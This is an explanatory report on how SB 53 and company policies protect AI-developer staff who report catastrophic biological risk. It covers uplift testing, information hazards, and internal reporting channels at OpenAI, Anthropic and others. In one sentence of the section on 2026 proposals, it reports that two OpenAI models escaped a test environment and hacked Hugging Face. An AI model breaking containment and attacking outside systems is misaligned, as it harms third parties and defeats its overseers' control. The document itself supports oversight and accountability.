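# Whistleblower channels for reporting catastrophic biological risk at AI developers

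## What AI company staff know about biological risk and why the law gave them little protection

A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger there to someone who can act on it. Whistleblowers can report through an internal channel to a manager, a compliance office or the board, or through an external channel to a government body, such as a state attorney general. They can also disclose the problem publicly by going to the press or speaking openly.

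An AI model that helps a researcher develop a treatment may also be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer's staff tend to find out first how much help it gives, because they test the model before release, often with its safeguards off. Before 2025, a California employee who reported such a danger to the authorities had little legal protection if the company then fired them, unless the company had also broken a law. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, added some of the missing protection.

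### How developers test for biological uplift

"Uplift" means how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, beyond what they could do with other tools such as web search. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Developers estimate uplift with expert red-teaming, question sets and, more rarely, controlled trials.

In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and grade the help they get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model open only to vetted users, sets out grades from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple search) through 2 (specific information that saves an expert meaningful time) to 4 (insights that few experts could supply). The biology experts' median score was 2, and nobody gave a 4. The panels are small, though, so single opinions weigh a lot. Two chemists rated the model equal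 to a knowledgeable expert, and a third scored it 0. Reviewers also caught errors of scale and guessed figures. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward, which is a reason to doubt that an expert's rating applies to a beginner.

Question sets are cheaper and give cleaner numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's results on 322 virology troubleshooting questions. Each describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Astra scored 55.78%, while 36 virologists recruited for comparison by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, averaged 22.1%. On another set, about errors in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, well below the 54% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile. It passed OpenAI's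 thresholds on three of four sets, one of them only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. OpenAI therefore treated Astra as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. The company called this a precaution and said laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

A controlled trial comes closer to measuring how much a model helps, because it compares people who have one with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest such trial to put novices in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience either to use the internet and the leading models of the day, with safety classifiers off (77 people), or to use the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks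 in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance.

So few participants finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

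The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the laboratory trial with a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice, so a lack of hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply, is only part of the explanation. In the original count, 56 of 60 participants chose correctly at one planning step that needs only a computer. The reanalysis found that only 29 had started lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes behind this result. The trial is therefore decent evidence about the models of mid-2025 but offers little reassurance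 about those on sale in December 2026.

Trained biologists seem to benefit more from the models, at least when writing protocols. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virological procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the attempt. The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, and they did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 failures as its threshold for notable capability.

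Trials like these remain uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one at only one of seven developers, Anthropic. They are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, concluded that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules. Release decisions therefore rely on the faster tests and the judgement of the employees and contractors who ran them.

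### What staff see and outsiders do not

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a report called a system card with each new model. Their 2026 cards give scores, scoring rubrics and the thresholds each company set for itself, but the company chooses what to include. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, and the card links to a redacted copy of the company's August 2026 risk report. Testers at both companies also work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the usual safeguards. They see the actual dangerous answers, which the cards reduce to scores.

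The same goes for safeguards that fail. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its protections. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1. Someone who maintains the safeguards would know about the less severe ones, how long each took to fix, and whether a worse one turned up after the card came out.

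Disagreements over thresholds are even harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The evidence was mixed. In a defensive exercise on crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists using the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists. In a separate misuse exercise, every team's plan had critical gaps.

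To settle such a question, subject experts write up their findings, Anthropic gathers internal feedback, and one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision. Readers of the card learn the decision and some of the reasoning, but not whether anyone objected during the feedback round. Although there is no public sign that anyone did, an employee who thought the officer was wrong would be disputing a decision whose full record outsiders cannot read.

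Staff also use models that the public does not have. OpenAI used Astra internally before release, first under restricted access and then more broadly, and paused internal workloads that did not meet its new safeguards. It took these steps because of the model's hacking ability, not its biological abilities, and described them publicly on the day of release. If a company only uses a model internally, it may never publish a card for that model, and its staff may be the only people who know about the model's biological abilities.

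### Information hazards, and the difference between a warning and the help itself

Unlike evidence of fraud, the evidence an employee would use to report any of this can itself be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several kinds, including data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and attention hazards, which can arise from merely drawing attention to a dangerous possibility that is already public.

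That distinction is useful for biological reports. A report can contain a conclusion, such as that a model gives expert-level help with a restricted step. It can also contain the help itself, meaning the model's answers and the prompts that draw them out. Those answers and prompts are a data hazard no matter who holds them. The conclusion is much less useful to an attacker, and it is often enough to show an official that something needs investigating. Companies state such conclusions openly. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed the model could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor.

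Disclosing a conclusion without the supporting details still carries some risk, since a would-be attacker can learn from it which model to try. Disclosing that a model is capable adds little risk once the developer has announced it, but disclosing that its safeguard does not work is more sensitive, at least until someone fixes the safeguard, because it gives people a reason to look for the flaw.

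### The law before SB 53

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies to employees in every industry. It forbids employers from retaliating against employees who report information to a public agency, the police, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists. Employees can be mistaken, as long as they have reasonable cause for their belief. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that they must believe somebody has violated a law. Before SB 53, the statute therefore did not protect employees who reported a grave danger that broke no law.

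Suppose an employee found in early 2025 that a model gave expert-level help with a restricted step, and the company meant to release it anyway. Safety frameworks were largely voluntary at the time, so a company that ignored its own framework had not obviously broken any law. A lawyer might have looked for another violation, perhaps a misleading statement to customers or investors, and based the report on that. The employee's protection would then have depended on the strength of that legal theory, and hardly at all on how dangerous the model was.

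Contractors had less protection than employees because Section 1102.5 does not cover them. LawAI points out that frontier AI companies frequently use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluation. Some of the people who saw a model's biological output most closely therefore could not rely on the section even when they had a clear breach of law to report. New York's whistleblower law was broader because it covers contractors and also protects reports of a substantial and specific risk to public health or safety.

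Federal law already contained a similar test. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger", with no need to show that anyone broke the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the act covers only government employees, so a virologist on an AI company's red team could not invoke it. The federal statutes that protect private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and the protections in both grew out of financial misconduct. These statutes would rarely cover a warning about what a model can do in a laboratory.

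### The 2024 dispute at OpenAI

These gaps drew wide attention in 2024 through a dispute that was not specifically about biology. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, could keep nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares already earned) only by signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, putting the equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues, who recount the dispute in an opinion article arguing for stronger federal protection, say that OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

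The law was of little use to Kokotajlo because he wanted to warn the public, and section 1102.5 protects reports to government and to people inside the company. It also requires a suspected violation of law, and he was concerned about where the technology was heading.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that sweeping confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up. They also argued that they were not helped by ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report violations, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

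Legislators took up the second complaint within a year. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken a law. The bill had not passed when California enacted SB 53 that September. SB 53 extended the state's whistleblower protection for some employees to cover reports of catastrophic risks that involve no violation of law.

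## Which employees and which biological concerns SB 53 protects

SB 53 does not protect everyone at an AI company who reports a biological danger. The employer, the person and the concern must all fit the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). An employee can work through them as four questions:

1. Is the employer a frontier developer?
2. Is the person an employee, and if so, a covered employee?
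3. Does the information show a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53?
4. Does the person have reasonable cause to believe that it does?

In a hypothetical case, a researcher on a large AI company's biosecurity team compares novices using the company's new model with novices using only web search. The model gives the novices expert-level help with a restricted step, even with its safeguards on. The company releases the model anyway and states in its published report that it found no such help in testing.

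### Is the employer a frontier developer?

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", which is a foundation model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to frontier developers of any size, but large ones have more duties, so their staff have more kinds of violation to report.

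A company with one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. Its covered employees can report dangers from any of its foundation models, including smaller ones, because the whistleblower rules in the Labor Code use the term "foundation model" to define catastrophic risk. The companies' transparency duties are in a different code and apply to "frontier models". A false public statement about a smaller model might therefore not violate SB 53, even though covered employees could report a danger from the same model.

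That difference looked minor until December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the same day that these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used far fewer operations than the threshold. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning too, so the figure can fairly be compared with the legal threshold.

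Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. McCandlish expected a lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, which suggests that some are already covered. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10^26 operations. But companies usually keep their operation counts secret. In January 2026 LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. An employee without access to training records may be unable to answer the first of the four questions.

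The disclosure therefore probably affects what Anthropic's staff can report more than whether SB 53 protects them at all. If training the researcher's model took half of 10^26 operations, the researcher could still report the danger, provided the company had trained another model above the threshold. But the company could argue that its misleading report on the researcher's model did not violate SB 53.

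The threshold covers the right firms only as long as dangerous capabilities require a lot of training compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, so a company that trained efficiently enough could match the biological abilities of a leading model without becoming a frontier developer, and its staff would have no SB 53 protection. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25, although it expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

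Suppose the researcher instead works for a start-up that trained a model only on biological data, with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the model gives the same expert-level help. SB 53 does not protect a report about the danger or about a false statement, because the start-up is not a frontier developer. Even with more compute, a model with narrow data and narrow uses might not be a foundation model. Fine-tuning another company's large model would probably not make the start-up a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

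The researcher would have to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, and find a violation of some other law. Legislators knew of this gap and wrote in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Is the person a covered employee?

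SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". One of the four kinds of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A researcher whose job is to assess whether a model could contribute to that kind of harm almost certainly qualifies.

It is less clear whether SB 53 protects employees elsewhere in the company. On the broader of two readings LawAI sets out, anyone who works on information security is responsible for addressing the risk of a critical safety incident, because the Labor Code's list of such incidents includes unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to loss of property. On the narrower reading, only the safety team counts, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording is broad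 enough to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but that a court may have to decide.

For biological concerns, coverage is uncertain for people whose work affects the risk but who don't have "safety" in their job title. An engineer who maintains the filter that blocks dangerous biology requests is plausibly "addressing" the risk, as is someone who removes hazardous material from the training data. A product manager who helps decide whether to release the model might be "managing" it. These people have a decent argument that the statute's wording covers them, but their position is less certain than that of the researcher, who can point to a job description.

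A contracted red-teamer who made the same discovery would have no protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5, since both cover only employees. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, point out that a non-disclosure agreement can stop an outside evaluation organisation from taking its concerns to a regulator, or even to the developer's board. They think a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers certain contractors. LawAI thinks this argument is most likely to succeed for contractors who work full-time for one company on long-term contracts, because a court might treat them as employees. The argument would be of little use to a virologist hired for two weeks of testing. The virologist could still give the finding to a covered employee at the developer, and the law would protect that employee's report.

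LawAI notes that the Labor Code governs only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, so a teammate in another state or country may have different rights.

### When a biological danger is reportable

A covered employee can report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. The definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so the researcher could have reported the test result before the model was released.

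One part of the definition requires, for biology, that the model be capable of "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon. The statute does not define "expert-level", but the phrase describes the quality of the help, so help to a novice can qualify. Companies' own tests offer some guidance, such as specialists' ratings of a model's answers or comparisons of its scores with those of virologists. A company could argue that good answers on paper do not always help in a laboratory, and could cite the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than those without it. The researcher's result is harder to dismiss because it comes from novices who used the model, though the company could still question how closely the test resembled real laboratory work.

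To qualify, a concern must also involve a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. An employee can reasonably expect harm on that scale from an agent that spreads from person to person, but for one that doesn't, the estimated number of casualties may depend on guesses about the attacker's skill and target. The risk that a model helps someone poison a few people is too small to qualify. LawAI notes that even a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person.

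The harm must all arise from a "single incident". An outbreak that began with one release would presumably qualify, even if people fell ill over many months. If several unconnected attackers each used the model's help to harm 20 people, the definition would be harder to meet, because no single attack would harm more than 50. An employee worried about many small attacks may therefore have a serious concern that does not count as a reportable catastrophic risk.

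The statute also excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion makes sense for a model that repeats a textbook, but it is less clear how it applies when a model gathers facts from dozens of papers or works out why a user's experiment failed. The company could say that every fact was already public. The researcher could answer that no public source offered the same help in a similar form, and the comparison with web search would support that answer.

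Finally, the danger must be "specific and substantial", which SB 53 also leaves undefined. A general belief that AI will make biological attacks easier is unlikely to be specific enough, but the researcher can identify a particular model, a restricted step and a test in which the safeguards failed. If the safeguards had reliably blocked the help, the company could have argued more easily that the danger was not substantial, and the researcher would have needed evidence that users could bypass them.

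### Why a false statement is easier to report

In the example, the company has also published a report that contradicts the researcher's result, and may have broken two SB 53 rules by doing so. The first forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. The second requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model.

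A researcher who reports the danger has to predict how many people a misuse of the model could harm, and in how many incidents. Reporting the false statement can start with comparing the internal test results to the published report. An official with no training in virology can follow that comparison and may not need to see any of the model's answers.

The statement must still concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and the error must be material. SB 53 also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The company might say that its reviewers thought the researcher's test was too small to rely on, or that they gave more weight to another study. That defence would be much weaker if an internal message showed that managers accepted the result and chose to leave it out.

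If the researcher finished the test a month after release, the company's report may have been accurate when it was published. Ganz and Koch observe that SB 53 does not require developers to update an assessment when they discover a new risk. The danger would be reportable immediately. The old report might not be a violation, but repeating its claim after learning the result could be.

The distinction between a danger and a violation matters most for staff outside safety work. An engineer who builds the company's billing software might see both the test results and the published report. The engineer is not a covered employee on the narrow reading and probably not on the broad one, so SB 53 probably does not protect a report about the danger alone. But a false statement prohibited by SB 53 violates state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation to the government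 or a manager. SB 53 expressly preserves that right in Labor Code section 1107.1, in what FindLaw labels subdivision (j).

If the company instead publishes an honest report stating that the model gives novices expert-level help, and releases the model anyway, the public faces the same danger. The researcher, as a covered employee, can still report that danger, but the engineer no longer has a false statement to report and may have no protection.

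The engineer's best remaining argument would rest on the company's "frontier AI framework", the document in which a large frontier developer must explain how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework. If the company promised in its framework to apply stronger safeguards to a model with this ability, then released the model without them, any employee could report the violation. The argument therefore depends on how firm the company's promises are. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

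Staff at frontier developers with revenue below $500 million have fewer violations to report, because these companies do not have to publish a framework or summarise their risk assessments. The companies still must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. However, SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the state has less power to act on a report about a smaller one.

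### How sure does the employee need to be?

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation. Section 1102.5 uses the same standard, which LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers. The researcher would want to point to facts, such as the test's results, its design and any replies from colleagues who reviewed it. A rumour about somebody else's test would be much weaker evidence.

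Critics think the standard is more demanding than it looks. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that whistleblowers would have to show that a risk was foreseeable, material and capable of harming more than 50 people, and that companies would contest each term in court. Luskin concludes that the law's vague definitions and narrow qualifications make it "all but unusable". Tracy Rosenberg of the transparency group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press in 2025 that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a safety problem would cause so much damage.

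These criticisms overstate the burden of proof, since the employee needs reasonable cause for their belief, not proof that the disaster would happen. But the belief must be about a large number of casualties in one incident, which few people can estimate with confidence. LawAI, which views SB 53 more favourably overall, also worries that this requirement will discourage potential whistleblowers. A biosecurity researcher with a controlled comparison is in a better position than most. Someone who has seen only a few alarming answers from a model would struggle to know whether the law protects them, and could stay quiet as a result.

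SB 53 lets a covered employee report a danger before anyone comes to harm, and for biological risks this is the most valuable thing the law protects. A common criticism misreads the law on this point. The Public Press reported that employees are protected mainly for reporting problems that have already caused injury or death, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. But the list of incidents determines who counts as a covered employee, without limiting what that employee can report. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, hesitantly gave the same answer when the outlet asked him about it: "I think it would be before or after."

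### How the bill became narrower

Much of the criticism comes from people who had supported an earlier version of the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version for a hearing in July. Any employee of a large developer, including a billing engineer, could report that its activities posed a catastrophic risk, and the risk did not also have to be a "specific and substantial danger". The bill also covered contractors, such as contracted red-teamers, and organisations that assessed catastrophic risks for the developer, along with their staff.

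Most of this was removed from the bill between 2 and 5 September, shortly before the legislature passed it. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), attributes the changes since the committee's earlier approval to an effort to address opponents' concerns. It lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections, the exemption for publicly available information and the good-faith exception for false statements. The maximum civil penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million.

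One change widened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, which helps an employee with a biological concern. But the definition also became narrower in another way, because the July version counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which could have included a series of small attacks by one group, and the final version counts only a single incident.

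It is not clear who asked for the cuts to whistleblower protection. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and the Senate Rules Committee did not release any direct communications with his office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the cuts, saying that AI companies worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly.

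That argument has some force, because a large company may have thousands of employees and contractors, most of whom know little about biological testing. It is weaker for the specialists companies hire to do that testing, who often see the evidence first-hand. The protection would also have covered only disclosures to the authorities and the developer, not to the press. The expert group that Governor Newsom had convened to advise on AI policy recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties. A rule that protected outside evaluators but not every temporary worker would have met much of Gandhi's concern.

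### Changes and proposals in 2026

The definitions appear not to have changed in 2026. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), which covers the AI bills Newsom signed on 30 September, describes new rules on workplace surveillance, deepfakes and gene synthesis, but no change to SB 53's whistleblower protections. The gene synthesis law, AB 1864, requires companies that make genetic material to verify their customers and check what they are sending. Employees of those companies could report violations of it under section 1102.5, but the law does not regulate AI models' responses to users. No court ruling or official guidance appears to have addressed who counts as a covered employee.

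The companies themselves have proposed changes. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53's duties to frontier models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and no disclosure rule was triggered. New duties would give every employee more violations to report. However, OpenAI defined the incidents it meant as breaches of another organisation's security and confidential information, so the proposal would do little for someone with a biological concern. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would help more, because it would cover more developers and make false statements about more models reportable.

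*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, says it is still an open question for California which companies the law should cover. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets the definitions, which is difficult while training compute remains secret. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations. The required review does not include the definition of a covered employee, so protecting billing engineers and contracted red-teamers would require a separate amendment.

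## Reporting a biological concern inside the company

Under SB 53, covered employees whose concerns meet these definitions can report them to the company, to the authorities or to both, in any order. For some biological concerns, the company is the better place to start.

### The process SB 53 requires

Every large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, guarantees access only to covered employees who believe in good faith that their information indicates a reportable danger or a violation of SB 53. Smaller frontier developers don't have to offer the process, but the ban on retaliation still applies to them.

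The company must update the person who made the report once a month on the status of the investigation and the actions it has taken in response. If the report is anonymous, the company needs a way to exchange messages with that person without identifying them. The law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and does not define "reasonable". LawAI warns that staff may avoid a channel run by the company's own lawyers or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. SB 53 prohibits neither arrangement. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), from the legal publisher CEB, advises developers to use confidential channels with trained staff, but this advice is not a legal standard.

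At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, so a concern reaches people beyond the managers who first handled it. The National Law Review describes the duty as sharing summaries, but the statute refers to the disclosures and responses themselves. A company that followed the statute literally would circulate any hazardous biological detail in a report to people who do not need it.

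If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, though the wording does not expressly forbid the company from doing so. The exception covers only the accused person. If a researcher reports that the head of research, an officer of the company, suppressed a test result before a release, the other officers would still receive the report, including any who had approved that release.

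### Good faith is enough to report, but not to be protected

An employee needs only an honest belief to use the process in good faith, but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee also had reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose a member of the biosecurity team hears from a colleague that a safeguard failed in testing, believes it, and files an anonymous report without having seen the results. That is a proper use of the process. But if the company works out who wrote the report and fires them, they have no retaliation claim under SB 53's main protection unless they can show reasonable cause, LawAI explains. The safest course is to look at the results first, if the employee's job already gives access to them.

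Inside the company, SB 53 protects a disclosure to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It may not protect a message to a teammate who has neither kind of authority.

Company policies can promise more than the statute. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", and it sets no minimum number of casualties. However, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, cautions in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly. US technology companies also typically reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. An employee fired in breach of such a policy might have no claim unless a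 statute also applied.

### How the companies' policies compare

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a dedicated whistleblowing policy, but Anthropic's covers only breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The most recent independent comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), found no equivalent public document from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI as of 3 June. Outsiders know about those three companies' arrangements mainly from their codes of conduct and their answers to the institute's surveys, including *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) gives the fullest description of how Anthropic routes reports.

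| Company | Who receives reports | Contractors and former staff | Board or outside party |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance, which runs the anonymous Integrity Line; managers, HR and Legal also take misconduct reports | Contractors covered; former staff named only in the EU appendix | Compliance may refer a concern to a board committee |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer (December 2025 version) | Both protected | NAVEX, an outside service, carries anonymous reports |
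| Google DeepMind | Ethics officer, compliance, legal or HR | Both protected, with fewer channels than current staff | A board member or committee, or an outside party, can receive reports |
| Meta | Under a planned protocol, an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Both protected under the existing policy | An outside provider runs a reporting line; Meta has announced no board role in the planned protocol |
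| xAI | Manager, legal or HR | No answer given | Neither named |

At OpenAI, how an employee frames a report affects how the company handles it. The researcher in the earlier example could report both a danger and a false statement. OpenAI would treat an unlawful false statement as "misconduct". It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, checks investigators for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. The danger would be an "AI safety concern", which Compliance reviews with subject experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the company has already made a business decision with the appropriate people involved. OpenAI sets no deadline for this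 review, which it says is not a formal investigation. The researcher would therefore do well to report both issues together and identify each clearly.

AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, but found no explicit commitment to SB 53's monthly updates, its quarterly reports to directors, or a separate process for cases involving senior leaders. The law binds OpenAI either way, but an employee who read only the policy would not know to expect these things. OpenAI goes further than the law by not limiting the Integrity Line to covered employees, so a billing engineer or a contracted red-teamer can use it. However, it asks contractors to take some misconduct concerns to their primary employer first, and a staffing agency is poorly suited to receive a biological concern.

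Anthropic's arrangement creates a conflict of interest for its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and in the version of the arrangement AIWI described, the officer also receives reports that the company has broken its scaling policy. Complaints about the officer go to the president instead, so an employee who thinks the officer and the chief executive misjudged a model would have to decide whether that concern counts as such a complaint. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a February 2026 revision added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries. Anthropic handles violations of law under a separate, unpublished internal policy, so outsiders cannot tell how it would treat a report of a false public statement.

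xAI has disclosed the least. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy explicitly covered violations of laws and regulations, and selected none of the options about safety concerns. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the author's identity. Since SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the two companies' combined revenue has very probably made xAI a large frontier developer, which must offer the SB 53 process. It does not have to publish the details.

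The Future of Life Institute scored AI developers' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each out of 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The gaps between the top three are too small to guide a decision, and some individual scores look wrong. For example, OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes it. The institute also gave zero wherever it found no information, so a low score can result from secrecy as well as from a bad process.

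The published material is weakest on how to handle hazardous biological detail. OpenAI shares reports only with people who need to know, but it has no specific rule for dangerous material, and the other companies have not publicly described one. All five scored zero on secure documentation and on rules for keeping and deleting reports. An employee therefore cannot assume that it is safe to submit a model's hazardous answers through a hotline, particularly if an outside vendor runs it. The employee can instead report the conclusion and where the company already keeps the evidence.

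### What speaks for going inside first

A company's biosecurity team may already hold the model's dangerous answers, the prompts and the test records. In that case, discussing them with the team creates no new copies and gives nobody new access. Reporting to a compliance officer or a director may not have this advantage, since they may be as unfamiliar with the material as a government official.

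The company can also act fastest, because it can tighten a filter, withdraw access to a model or postpone a release within hours. No outside body can do that as easily, and LawAI doubts that California's authorities have clear power to make a company change its plans when it has broken no law. Colleagues can also catch mistaken concerns. An apparent safeguard failure might come from a test version that never had safeguards, and a short conversation could reveal that before anyone opens a case.

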